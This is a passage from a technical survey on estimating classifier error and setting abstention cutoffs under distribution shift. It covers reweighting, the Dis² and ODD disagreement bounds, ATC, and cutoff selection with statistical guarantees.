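The estimated target error is the average of w over the source examples, counting correct answers as zero. In the two-input example, covariate shift gives weights of 0.76/0.55 = 1.38 for a and 0.24/0.45 = 0.53 for b. Errors on a made up 10% of the source examples and errors on b made up 5%, so the estimate is 0.10 × 1.38 + 0.05 × 0.53 = 16.5%. Label shift gives weights of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for class 0 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for class 1. The errors on a belong to class 1 and those on b to class 0, so the estimate is 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 12.0%.

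Reweighting also gives the selective risk at any cutoff directly:

R_T(τ) = (average of w over source examples that the model answers wrongly at τ, counting all others as zero) / P_T[s(x) ≥ τ]

At the cutoff where the model answers only on b, the estimated error rate is 0.05 × 1.6 / 0.24 = 33.3% under label shift and 0.05 × 0.53 / 0.24 = 11.1% under covariate shift. Methods that can estimate error at a specific cutoff have a large practical advantage over those that estimate only overall accuracy.

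The two assumptions require different information. Under label shift, the user needs only the new class proportions, which they can find from how often the model gives each answer on the target, as in the equation for π. This works if the classes produce different patterns of inputs. If input a made up 60% of each class, it would make up 60% of the target whatever the class proportions were, so its share could not be used to find them.

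Under covariate shift, the user must estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become, which is difficult for images and text. Every kind of target input must also occur in the source data, because reweighting can't make up for missing examples. A new domain may well contain questions unlike any in the old one.

Reweighting can also handle more complicated shifts. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) covers the case where class proportions change differently in each group of people, but the model's error rate within each class and group stays the same. The user calculates the error for each group as in the example, then averages these errors, weighting each group by its share of the target.

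Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study source data in which only some people have labels, such as patients whose doctors ordered a test. They multiply the covariate-shift weight by a second weight that is larger for labeled people whose characteristics made a test unlikely. On hospital records, their estimates were closer to the true target error than estimates from methods that corrected only for covariate shift or only for missing labels. They state that the covariate-shift assumption is not directly testable from the observed data, so the user must justify it from knowledge of the domain.

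Under covariate shift, a method can also formally guarantee selective risk. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit on selective risk with a minimum coverage, so that a system cannot meet the limit by refusing almost every question. The procedure either certifies a cutoff that meets both conditions or certifies none. It certified a cutoff in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of the certified cutoffs broke either condition, whereas a simple plug-in method without a guarantee failed in 662 settings. In a test that moved from questions about Wikipedia (SQuAD) to questions about news articles (NewsQA), the procedure certified no cutoff. The paper also proves that if the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can give such certificates in general, whatever the sample size.

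### The Dis² bound

Users often do not know what kind of shift they face. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gives an upper bound on the error that does not require weights. The method, Dis², trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target.

For two classifiers h and h′, the disagreement discrepancy is the share of target inputs on which they disagree minus the share of source inputs on which they disagree:

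Δ(h, h′) = D_T(h, h′) − D_S(h, h′)

Let y* be the rule that gives the right label on both domains. A model's disagreement with y* is its error, so the following lemma comes directly from the definition:

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*)

The user does not know y* on the target and substitutes the critic h′ for it. The central assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels:

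Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′)

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because nobody chose the true labels to make the model fail, whereas the user trains the critic for that purpose. The critic is a linear function of the model's internal features or of its logits (raw output scores). They cite evidence that linear functions of such features can be accurate even after large shifts. If a simple critic trained to disagree with the model as much as possible still rarely does, they consider it more likely that the model is accurate than that the true labels follow a very complicated rule.

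With n_S labeled source examples and n_T unlabeled target inputs, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

The last term allows for random variation in the samples. Suppose the source error is 10% and the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs, a discrepancy of 23 points. With 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points, so the target error is at most 36.4%.

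In the two-input example, the critic with the largest discrepancy disagrees with the model only on input a, and its discrepancy is 76 − 55 = 21 points. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is 15 + 21 = 36%, which holds whether the error rate is 12.0% or 16.5%. The user does not have to decide between label shift and covariate shift, but the bound is more than twice either error rate.

The bound still depends on both domains having the same labeling rule. If only that rule changes (pure concept shift), every critic's discrepancy is zero no matter how many errors the model makes. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) adds a term to the bound for this case. The term is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type can have on the two domains, and measuring it requires target labels.

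### Training the critic

Gradient-based training cannot maximize the discrepancy directly, because the count of disagreements changes in jumps. Rosenfeld and Garg use a smooth loss for each half of the task. On the source, the critic minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, with the model's answers as the labels. On the target, it minimizes a disagreement loss:

log₂(1 + e^m)

Here m is the critic's raw score for the model's answer minus its average raw score for the other classes. The loss is about 3.1 when m = 2 and about 0.2 when m = −2. When the critic agrees with the model, m is at least zero and the loss is at least 1, so a low average loss guarantees that the critic often disagrees with the model.

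Earlier methods used other losses, such as negative cross-entropy. Rosenfeld and Garg show that a critic can make some of these losses arbitrarily small while still agreeing with the model on most inputs. To avoid underestimating the discrepancy, they train several critics with different starting points and settings and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

### Accuracy and validity

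Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 sets of images, including photographs, satellite pictures and medical scans, with δ = 0.01. The table leaves out models with domain-adversarial training. Mean error is the average distance between the predicted and true accuracy. The validity rate is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the predicted error. The last column gives the average overestimate of accuracy in the cases where it did. Mean error and the overestimate are in percentage points.

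| Method | Mean error | Validity rate | Overestimate when invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% | 12.2 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 |
| Dis² on logits, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |
| Dis² on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Dis² on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |

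ATC was the most accurate method on average, but it underestimated the error in 70% of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ATC estimates the error itself, not an upper bound on it. Still, an estimator that missed equally often in each direction would underestimate the error in only about 50% of cases, so ATC tends to overestimate accuracy. These overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell.

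One fix is to subtract a safety margin from each estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg chose the margin using all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. The adjusted estimates fell slightly short of the target validity rate and had a higher mean error than Dis². Choosing the size of the margin also requires an assumption about the next shift.

Supporters can reply that the estimators' record across many shifts is better evidence than a plausible argument. Rosenfeld and Garg answer that relying on this record amounts to assuming that some unknown condition will hold again. They acknowledge that their own assumption is equivalent, apart from sampling error, to the bound it supports, so the theorem cannot persuade anyone who doubts the assumption. The advantage of their assumption is that a user can understand it well enough to predict when it might fail.

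### Domain-adversarial training

One such failure involves models trained to produce similar features on both domains. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to distinguish source inputs from target inputs using the model's features, while the model learns features that make this difficult. The aim is to make the model rely on patterns the two domains share.

This training also weakens the critic. Suppose that a critic has a discrepancy of Δ with the model. The user could guess that an input comes from the source if the critic and the model agree on it, and from the target if they disagree. With equal numbers of inputs from each domain, the share of right guesses would be

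½(1 − D_S) + ½D_T = (1 + Δ)/2

A discrepancy of 40 points would make 70% of the guesses about which domain an input came from right. If training has changed the features so that no simple classifier can guess the domain correctly more than 55% of the time, no critic that uses those features can have a discrepancy above 10 points. The true error may still have risen by much more, because inputs with similar features can still have different labels.

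For models trained with two domain-adversarial methods, DANN and CDAN, the validity rate of Dis² on logits fell to 75%. When the bound failed, it overestimated accuracy by 5.3 points on average, compared with 10.0 for ATC, whose validity rate was 18.3%. The bound was still valid in every case when the critic used all the features, with a mean error of 19.2 points. A user who knows how the developer trained the model can anticipate such failures and choose the more cautious full-feature version.

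### Whether the bounds are too loose

The strongest practical objection to error bounds is that they may be too high to be useful. A bound that is 15 points too high on average doesn't much help a user who wants at most 5% errors, even before the user converts it into a limit on selective risk. The bound is never below the source error plus the sampling term, because a critic that copies the model has a discrepancy of zero, so the largest discrepancy is never negative. The sampling term alone can exceed the user's target. With 1,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, it is 10.7 points, and bringing it below 5 points takes more than 4,600 examples from each domain.

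A user who follows such a bound strictly might have to abstain on every input. In that case, an estimate with an average error of 6.7 points may seem preferable, especially if mistakes do little harm and the user can label some answers later. Removing the sampling term reduces the mean error of Dis² to 8.3 points, but then one prediction in four is too optimistic.

Dis² is still much tighter than earlier bounds, which usually came out at or near 100% error. Those bounds measured the largest difference between the domains that any pair of classifiers of a given type could detect, while Dis² considers only the disagreements of one model. According to Rosenfeld and Garg, the bound remained informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

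Mishra and Liu tighten the bound further by changing how the critic treats inputs that could come from either domain. The critic has to agree with the model on these inputs because they resemble the source, and disagree because they also occur on the target. Mishra and Liu argue that this conflict makes the critic too pessimistic. They train a classifier to tell the domains apart, then weight each target input's disagreement loss by the classifier's probability that the input comes from the target. The tighter bound relies on the further assumption that where the domains overlap, the model makes no more errors on the target than on the source.

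The next table gives the results from Mishra and Liu's tests of both methods, which used a set of online comments as well as the images. Each cell shows the mean error in percentage points and the validity rate.

| Critic | Dis² | ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 15.3, 98.9% | 11.9, 93.4% |
| Features | 28.4, 100% | 25.4, 98.9% |
| Logits, domain-adversarial training | 8.8, 75.0% | 7.4, 73.3% |
| Features, domain-adversarial training | 18.9, 100% | 16.6, 93.3% |

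ODD reduced the mean error on logits by 3.4 points, but its bound failed in 6.6% of cases, more than the 1% that δ = 0.01 should allow. The failures were small, with ODD overestimating accuracy by 2.5 points on average where Dis² was valid and ODD was not. The improvement was largest where the model was still accurate on the target, probably because those domains overlapped more with the source. On the hardest domains, the bound was nearly as loose as before.

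Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the critic. They prove that with more than two classes, minimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can miss the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic of any complexity. When this happens, the critic is not pessimistic enough, and the bound looks tight because it is too low. The same flaw affects ODD.

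The problem arises for inputs that are somewhat more common on the target than on the source. Suppose a task has ten classes and one kind of input makes up 6% of the source and 10% of the target. Disagreeing with the model on these inputs would raise the discrepancy by 4 points. But the loss favors agreement whenever the source share is more than about 0.56 times the target share, and here it is 0.6 times.

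Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic gives to the model's answer. The critic can then spread the remaining probability over the other classes in any way. They prove that minimizing this loss leads to the largest discrepancy, given enough data and a flexible enough critic. In tests on 130 combinations of shifts and models, the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. With two classes, the old and new losses are equivalent.

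The new loss makes the bound more reliable but not tighter. Even with the new loss, the bound failed more often than δ allowed when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they had checked only models without domain-adversarial training, whereas Marchant and colleagues included models trained with two domain-adversarial methods, DANN and CDAN.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Mishra and Liu added the only text data, a set of online comments, and left large language models to future work. The critic needs a fixed list of classes, so anyone applying the bound to open-ended answers would first have to define when two answers disagree.

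## Whether an accuracy estimate yields a sound cutoff

Most of the estimators predict overall accuracy, but a cutoff has to limit selective risk. The table shows two invented target domains. The model has 80% overall accuracy on both and answers the same number of inputs in each.

| | Safe domain | Risky domain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong in total | 200 | 200 |
| Answered at the cutoff | 500 | 500 |
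| Wrong among the answered | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong among the withheld | 180 | 80 |
| Selective risk | 4% | 24% |

For a target error rate of 5%, the cutoff is fine on the safe domain and lets through almost five times too many errors on the risky one. Even a perfect estimate of overall accuracy would be 80% on both. Let E be the overall error rate, c the coverage, R the selective risk and Q the error rate among the withheld answers. Then

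E = c · R + (1 − c) · Q

The user can measure c and estimate E, which leaves one equation with two unknowns.

Knowing every confidence score in addition to the overall accuracy is not enough to guarantee a sound cutoff. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for systems that rank candidate answers, such as possible diagnoses for a patient. In the paper's construction, each input has two independent random numbers, U and V, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top candidate scores U and the runner-up scores U − V. Suppose the top candidate is right whenever U is above 0.5. A cutoff of 0.5 on the top score then answers half the inputs and gets all of them right. Now suppose instead that the top candidate is right whenever V is above 0.5. The scores and the overall accuracy of 50% are the same, but half of the answers above the cutoff are wrong. The proof covers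 only methods that work from the scores, not methods that also use the inputs or run experiments on the model.

### What overall error alone allows

The answered inputs can't contain more errors than the whole domain does, so

R ≤ E / c

Selective risk is at most the overall error divided by coverage, so with an overall error of 20% and a coverage of 50%, it is at most 40%. Dividing an upper bound on overall error, such as Dis², by coverage gives an upper bound on selective risk.

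This bound does little to help choose a cutoff. Coverage is never above 1, so E/c is never below E. If E is above the target error rate, the bound exceeds the target at every cutoff. If E is at or below the target, the model can answer everything and needs no cutoff. The bound also gets looser as the cutoff gets stricter. With E at 20%, it rises from 40% to 80% when coverage falls from 50% to 25%.

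Overall accuracy is more useful for showing that a goal is out of reach. If a model is right on a share A of all inputs and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on the answered inputs is at most A/c. Jiang, Fu and colleagues apply this limit to eight small language models, whose top diagnosis was right for at most 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. If such a model answered only the best 10% of cases, it would be right on at most 46% of them. Three configurations of larger models got 15.8% to 22.4% right, so the limit no longer ruled out any target at 10% coverage. A user who estimates a model's accuracy at 60% and wants an error rate of at most 5% can also conclude that coverage cannot exceed about 63%.

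A ranking assumption tightens the upper bound. Suppose that on the target, a higher-scoring answer is never more likely to be wrong than a lower-scoring one. The answered inputs then have an error rate no higher than the withheld ones, and since E is an average of the two rates,

R ≤ E

In the example, the limit falls from 40% to 20%, which rules out the risky domain. The new limit is still four times the 5% target, because the assumption does not specify how much more accurate the high-scoring answers are.

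The assumption also implies that selective risk never rises as the cutoff gets stricter, so if one cutoff is safe, all stricter ones are too. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports this pattern on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. Over six cutoffs from 0 to 0.95, selective accuracy rose at every step, from 34.8% to 98.6%, while coverage fell to 0.9%. This makes the assumption plausible for similar data, but measuring those accuracies required labels.

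To set a cutoff, the user needs an accuracy estimate for the answered inputs alone. Each estimator has a version that provides one, with a formula that follows from the estimator's definition. However, no published experiment appears to have used these versions of average confidence, disagreement or ATC to set a cutoff on a new domain and then measured the selective risk. Liu and colleagues have tested reweighting this way in simulations.

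### Mean confidence above the cutoff

For a model with calibrated scores, the predicted selective risk is one minus the mean confidence of the answers it gives:

R̂(τ) = 1 − mean of s(x) over target inputs with s(x) ≥ τ

The user sorts the target answers from most to least confident and lowers the cutoff as long as the mean confidence of the answers above it stays at or above 1 − α. If the scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and α is 5%, the cutoff is 0.90. The answers above it have a mean confidence of 0.95 and make up 20% of the inputs.

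For the cutoff to be sound, mean confidence must match accuracy on the answered inputs, not just over the whole domain. A model might be overconfident on its high-scoring answers and underconfident on its low-scoring ones. These errors can cancel over the whole domain, but once the cutoff removes the low-scoring answers, mean confidence exceeds accuracy on the rest.

The formula also caps the predicted risk at 1 − τ, because every answered input scores at least τ. At a cutoff of 0.8, the prediction can't exceed 20%, so it could not have reached the risky domain's 24%. With α = 5%, every cutoff of 0.95 or higher passes automatically. The method therefore can't detect the failure that matters most to a selective system, in which many highly confident answers are wrong.

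Difference of confidences has a similar version. Let C_S(τ) and C_T(τ) be the mean confidence among answered source and target inputs. Then

R̂_T(τ) = R_S(τ) + C_S(τ) − C_T(τ)

Suppose that above the cutoff, the source has a selective risk of 5% and a mean confidence of 97%, and the target has a mean confidence of 95%. The model is overconfident by 2 points on the source, so the predicted risk on the target is 7%. This is correct if the model is equally overconfident on the inputs it answers in the target domain. The predicted risk still has a ceiling, though a somewhat higher one. With a cutoff of 0.8, C_T can't fall below 80%, so the prediction can't exceed 22%.

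Confidence optimal transport can assign a label that contradicts a very confident answer, so it has no such ceiling in principle. In practice, it changes the least confident answers first, because their scores are closest to the other label. Suppose a model gives 40 "yes" answers at a confidence of 0.95 and 40 at 0.7, and the class proportions require 30 of them to become "no". All 30 come from the answers at 0.7. A cutoff of 0.9 withholds all the answers at 0.7, and the predicted risk among the rest is 5%, the same as with mean confidence. The user could instead run the matching on the answered inputs alone, but would then need the class proportions among those inputs, which depend on the cutoff.

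### Disagreement among the answered inputs

We can run a second model on the inputs that the first one answers and use the share on which the two disagree as the predicted selective risk. The table extends the two invented domains.

| Outcome among 500 answered inputs | Safe domain | Risky domain |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 455 | 370 |
| Only the answering model right | 25 | 10 |
| Only the second model right | 10 | 20 |
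| Both wrong, different answers | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 5 | 90 |
| Disagreement | 8% | 8% |
| Selective risk | 4% | 24% |

The disagreement rate includes inputs that only the answering model gets right, which are not its errors, and leaves out the errors that both models share. It equals selective risk only if these two groups are the same size. On the safe domain, the estimate of 8% would lead the user to reject a good cutoff. On the risky domain, the estimate is 16 percentage points too low.

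Abstention makes the disagreement rate less likely to match the error rate than it is over the whole domain. The cutoff selects inputs on which the answering model is confident, and the second model may find many of them harder. More of the disagreements are then the second model's mistakes, which raises the error estimate. Questions that both models get wrong in the same way also pass the cutoff if the answering model is confident, and these shared errors lower the estimate. Jiang and colleagues' 2021 theorem would apply if the ensemble were calibrated on the answered target inputs, but an ensemble can be calibrated over the whole target domain without being calibrated on those inputs.

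Some systems use agreement as the confidence score and answer only when all their models agree. They can't also use that agreement to estimate the remaining errors, because the models never disagree on the answered inputs. *VERDICT* (2026) gives an example using four programs that convert images of molecules into chemical structures. Accepting a structure when three of the four agreed covered 52.1% of the images, and 98.5% of the accepted structures were right. Requiring all four to agree cut coverage to 22.4% without raising the observed accuracy. At least 1.5% of the unanimous answers were therefore wrong, but counting disagreements would give an error rate of zero.

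Agreement-on-the-line is harder to apply to part of a domain. The user would have to measure accuracy and agreement on the inputs that one model answers, but each model answers a different set. The evidence from whole domains does not imply that the accuracy and agreement lines would still match on such sets. It is simpler to keep the method's estimate of overall accuracy and combine it with the confidence scores.

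### Matching the share of answered inputs

An older approach moves the cutoff so that the same share of inputs scores above it on both domains:

P_T[s(x) ≥ τ_T] = P_S[s(x) ≥ τ_S]

In *Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training*, RoyChowdhury, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019) used this rule to adapt detectors that find faces and pedestrians in images. They propose choosing a cutoff that gives a desired precision on labeled source images, such as 95% of detections being right, and moving it to the matching position among the target scores. They reason that a detector trained on labeled target data would produce target scores distributed like the source scores.

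The rule gave cutoffs of 0.66 for faces in surveillance video and 0.81 for pedestrians at night or in bad weather, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 when chosen by eye from five videos. RoyChowdhury and colleagues then retrained each detector on the detections above its cutoff. For faces, average precision, a summary of detection quality, was 16.71 with the automatic cutoff and 17.31 with the cutoff chosen by eye. For pedestrians, it was 27.11 with either cutoff. These results show that the rule was good enough for selecting training data, but not whether 95% of the selected detections were right.

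Setting the cutoff so that the model answers the same share of questions on the target as on the source preserves coverage but doesn't guarantee the same selective risk. It works if the shift changes the scores without changing which answers rank highest or how often answers at each rank are wrong, as when a duller camera lowers every score. But if the error rate at every rank is the same on both domains, overall accuracy must be the same too, so an estimate that accuracy has fallen contradicts the rule's assumption. The rule makes things worse when scores have fallen because the target is harder. If a cutoff of 0.8 answered 60% of the source and 50% of the target, the rule would lower the cutoff until the model again answered 60%, even though its answers are now more likely to be wrong and it should answer less.

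### Refitting the temperature to an accuracy estimate

An estimate of overall accuracy can be used to correct the scores themselves. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Test-Time Adaptation via Agreement-on-the-Line*, a version of their paper on adapted networks, choose the temperature T at which mean confidence on the unlabeled target equals the accuracy that ALine predicts:

mean over target inputs of max_k softmax_k(f(x)/T) = estimated accuracy

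Here f(x) is the vector of the model's raw scores, and softmax turns the scaled scores into a probability for each class k. If mean confidence is 90% and the estimated accuracy is 80%, the user raises T until mean confidence falls to 80%. The user can then apply the formula for mean confidence above a cutoff to the new scores.

Kim, Sun and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over several ranges of confidence. Each cell gives the error in percentage points before and after the refit and, in brackets, the lowest error any temperature could reach.

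| Corrupted images | Networks not adapted | Normalization adapted to the target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.48 → 9.71 (3.42) | 7.99 → 2.73 (2.49) |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.25 → 15.82 (3.09) | 9.59 → 2.85 (2.37) |
| ImageNet | 14.97 → 7.92 (1.79) | 3.21 → 1.98 (1.67) |

For adapted networks, the refit did almost as well as a temperature chosen with target labels. It was much less reliable for the original networks, whose accuracy ALine predicts less well, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images it made calibration slightly worse.

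A cutoff can be bad even when the calibration error is low. If the cutoff lies on the boundary between two confidence ranges, the error in the predicted selective risk is at most the calibration error divided by coverage. With a calibration error of 2.73 points and a coverage of 50%, the prediction could be off by up to 5.5 points, which is more than a 5% risk target itself. Kim, Sun and colleagues did not test any cutoffs.

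The refit also adjusts only one number, the temperature. Suppose it gives the 500 answered inputs in the opening example a confidence of 0.95 each and the 500 withheld inputs 0.65 each. Mean confidence is then 80%, which matches the accuracy on both domains, and the predicted selective risk is 5%. The actual risk is 4% on the safe domain but 24% on the risky one, where accuracy is 76% on the answered inputs and 84% on the withheld ones. With two classes, no temperature could correct this, because changing the temperature never changes how the inputs rank by confidence.

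### Carrying over error rates or wrong answers

The user can also combine labeled source answers with unlabeled target scores in two other ways, which depend on different assumptions. One assumes that an answer with a given score is equally likely to be wrong on both domains. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) uses this approach within a single domain to decide which documents a small model can sort and which need a large one. The method divides a labeled sample into 20 score ranges, measures the error rate in each, and multiplies that rate by the number of unlabeled documents in the range to estimate the number of errors. The full system met a 90% accuracy target on 95% of queries, with labels from the same pool as the other documents.

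In the table of 1,000 source questions near the start, the model was wrong on 12 of the 400 questions that scored at least 0.9 (3%) and on 18 of the 200 that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 (9%). Suppose that 360 target questions score at least 0.9 and another 140 score between 0.8 and 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.8, the expected number of errors is 0.03 × 360 + 0.09 × 140 = 23.4. The predicted selective risk is 23.4/500, or 4.7%, so the cutoff passes at α = 5%.

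The alternative is to assume that wrong answers have the same distribution of scores on both domains. The user takes the share of wrong source answers that score above the cutoff, multiplies it by the estimated overall error on the target, E_T, and divides by the target's coverage:

R̂_T(τ) = E_T · P_S[s(x) ≥ τ | wrong] / P_T[s(x) ≥ τ]

On the source, 30 of the 200 wrong answers (15%) scored at least 0.8. If the estimated overall error on the target is 30%, the predicted selective risk at 0.8 is 0.30 × 0.15 / 0.50 = 9%. At 0.9 it is 0.30 × 0.06 / 0.36 = 5%, so the user would choose the stricter cutoff.

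The same target scores therefore give a risk of 4.7% or 9% at a cutoff of 0.8, depending on the assumption. Choosing between the two assumptions is like choosing between covariate shift and label shift, with "right" and "wrong" as the classes. The first assumption fails if the target questions are harder even at the same score, and both fail if the target contains a new kind of mistake that the model makes confidently.

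A result for data without a shift supports the calculation with wrong answers. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) selects answers with nearly the same formula and proves that the expected error rate among them stays within the target if labeled and unlabeled inputs come from the same distribution. On difficult mathematics problems with a 5% target, the paper reports an error rate of 4.72%, against 11.32% for a comparison method. On a new domain, the user would replace the measured overall error with an estimate from ALine or another method. Any relative error in that estimate causes the same relative error in the prediction. If the true overall error is 40% and not 30%, the predicted 9% should have been 12%.

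### Why ATC needs a new threshold for each cutoff

ATC seems to offer an easier route, because it already counts each answer below its threshold t as an error. Applied unchanged to the answered inputs, it would give

R̂(τ) = P_T[τ ≤ s(x) < t] / P_T[s(x) ≥ τ]

Once τ reaches t, the numerator is empty and the predicted selective risk is zero.

ATC treats every answer that scores above its threshold t as correct, which is wrong even without any shift. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 inputs wrong. ATC then sets t so that 200 answers score below it. If 110 of the wrong answers score below t, the other 90 score above it. Abstaining below t leaves 800 answers, 90 of them wrong, which is a selective risk of 11.25%, while ATC predicts 0%. ATC's estimate of overall accuracy is still exactly right, because the 90 wrong answers above t cancel the 90 right answers below it. Abstaining removes those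 90 right answers, so they no longer offset the wrong ones.

The procedure also sets the cutoff too low. However strict the target, it never places the cutoff above t. If the user chooses the lowest cutoff with a predicted risk of at most 5%, the model answers the 800 inputs above t and 42 more below it, since 42/842 is just under 5%. At least 90 of these 842 answers are wrong, so the actual risk is at least 10.7%. Lowering α to 1% gives a coverage of 80.8% and a risk of at least 11.1%.

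Garg and colleagues fit t to match the number of source errors and do not claim that the answers below it are the errors. The repair is to match the number again for every cutoff, using only the answered source inputs:

1. Choose a candidate cutoff τ and measure the selective risk R_S(τ) on the source.
2. Among source answers that score at least τ, find a new threshold t_τ such that a share R_S(τ) of them scores below it.
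3. On the target, take the answers that score at least τ and calculate the share that scores below t_τ. This share is the predicted selective risk.

In the example, the model answers 800 source inputs at cutoff t and gets 90 wrong, so t_τ is set so that 90 of the 800 scores fall below it. The predicted risk on the source is now 11.25%, which matches the actual error rate. If the model answers 700 inputs on a target domain and 120 of them score below t_τ, the predicted risk there is 17.1%.

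The remaining error on the target is

R̂_T(τ) − R_T(τ) = (P_T[right and τ ≤ s(x) < t_τ] − P_T[wrong and s(x) ≥ t_τ]) / P_T[s(x) ≥ τ]

The repaired estimate is correct if, among the answered target inputs, right answers below t_τ are as common as wrong answers above it. This is a separate assumption for each cutoff. ATC's good record in estimating overall accuracy supports this assumption only when the system never abstains.

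The repair does work in the earlier toy model, where a reliable feature and a spurious one sometimes conflict. Suppose they conflict on half of the target inputs and the cutoff is at t, or |z| = 0.4. The model answers 80% of the inputs and gets 12.5% of those wrong. The original threshold predicts an error rate of 0%. The refitted threshold is at |z| = 0.6 and predicts exactly 12.5%, for the same reason that ATC's overall estimate was correct in this model. On real data, strict cutoffs would also leave few source errors for fitting t_τ. In the table of 1,000 source questions, a cutoff of 0.9 leaves only 12 errors.

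### Bounds for the answered inputs

Dividing an overall error bound by coverage never justifies a useful cutoff, but a user could bound the error on answered inputs directly. The lemma behind Dis² holds for any pair of distributions, including the source and target distributions restricted to inputs that score at least τ. Selective risk on the target therefore equals selective risk on the source plus the disagreement discrepancy between the model and the true labels on answered inputs. To bound this discrepancy, the user trains the critic on answered inputs only and assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large.

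The sampling term is a serious obstacle. With 600 answered source examples, 500 answered target inputs and δ = 0.01, it is 14.1 points. With ten times as many of each, it is still 4.5 points. At the stricter cutoff of 0.9, 10,000 examples from each domain would leave 4,000 answered source examples and 3,600 answered target inputs, giving a sampling term of 5.4 points. Adding this to the source risk of 3% gives 8.4%, which exceeds a 5% target even if the critic finds no disagreement.

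Reweighting under covariate shift leads more directly to a cutoff, but it matters which error rate the guarantee limits. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) gives a procedure that uses weighted source examples to decide whether to accept the model's answer for each target input. Its theorem implies that the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong is at most α on average. Selective risk is this share divided by coverage, so at 50% coverage, a 5% limit on the share allows a selective risk of 10%.

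Such guarantees need a larger allowance for random variation when the weights are large. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the allowance grows in proportion to the upper limit on the weights. If some inputs may be ten times as common on the target as on the source, the allowance is ten times as large as with a limit of one. Cutting off the largest weights reduces the variation but usually biases the estimate. The guarantee needs additional terms if the user estimates the weights or chooses the cutoff from the same data.

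### Choosing among many cutoffs

As with labeled data, a user who scans many cutoffs and takes the lowest one that passes will tend to pick one whose estimated risk is too low. Suppose 20 cutoffs all have a true risk of 6%, the target is 5%, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single cutoff passes by luck 16% of the time, but at least one of the 20 passes 97% of the time. In practice, neighboring cutoffs share most of their answers, so their errors are not independent, and the chance that at least one passes would be between 16% and 97%.

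Studies that choose cutoffs with labels show how large the effect can be. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) reports that some earlier methods for deciding when a cheap language model can replace an expensive one frequently fell below 65% precision when the user asked for 90%. *VERDICT* measured its two agreement rules on the same images it used to choose them. The observed accuracies were 88.8% and 98.5%, while lower bounds that account for this selection were 82.9% and 94.0%.

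More labels do not always produce a sound cutoff. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied a system that uses a cheaper model to judge which of two answers is better, keeps the verdict when the model's score is high, and otherwise uses GPT-6. When the cutoff was based on estimated accuracy alone, the system lost more than two points in 40–50% of repeated trials, regardless of the number of labels. A rule that aims exactly at the two-point limit will often exceed it. The trials also mixed two benchmarks, and the one on which a low cutoff was safe largely determined the cutoff.

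A safety margin helped. When the lower confidence bound on the system's performance had to pass, the failure rate fell to about 5% with 96 or 192 labels. Separate cutoffs for the two benchmarks reduced it to 0.6% and 0.1%. In the example with 20 cutoffs, requiring the estimate to be 1.64 standard deviations below the target cuts the chance that any of them passes from 97% to about 8%.

Testing cutoffs in a fixed order keeps the chance of a mistake from growing with the number of cutoffs. The user lists the cutoffs from strictest to loosest before looking at the estimates, tests them in that order, and stops at the first failure. A cutoff that is too risky can be accepted only if the first such cutoff on the list passes, so the chance of a mistake is no higher than for that single test. In the example, it is 16% without a margin and 0.4% with one. For labeled data, *Learn then Test* (2021)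 provides a suitable test, which calculates how likely the observed number of errors among the answered inputs would be if the true selective risk were above the target.

*Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) builds a margin for uncertainty into the choice of cutoff. The method needs labels for only some items in a new dataset. It fits a statistical model to the dataset's scores and calculates, for each cutoff, the probability that precision and recall meet the user's requirements. A user could require a probability of 95%, which would make the cutoff stricter when the estimate is uncertain. The reliability of these probabilities depends on how well the model fits the data.

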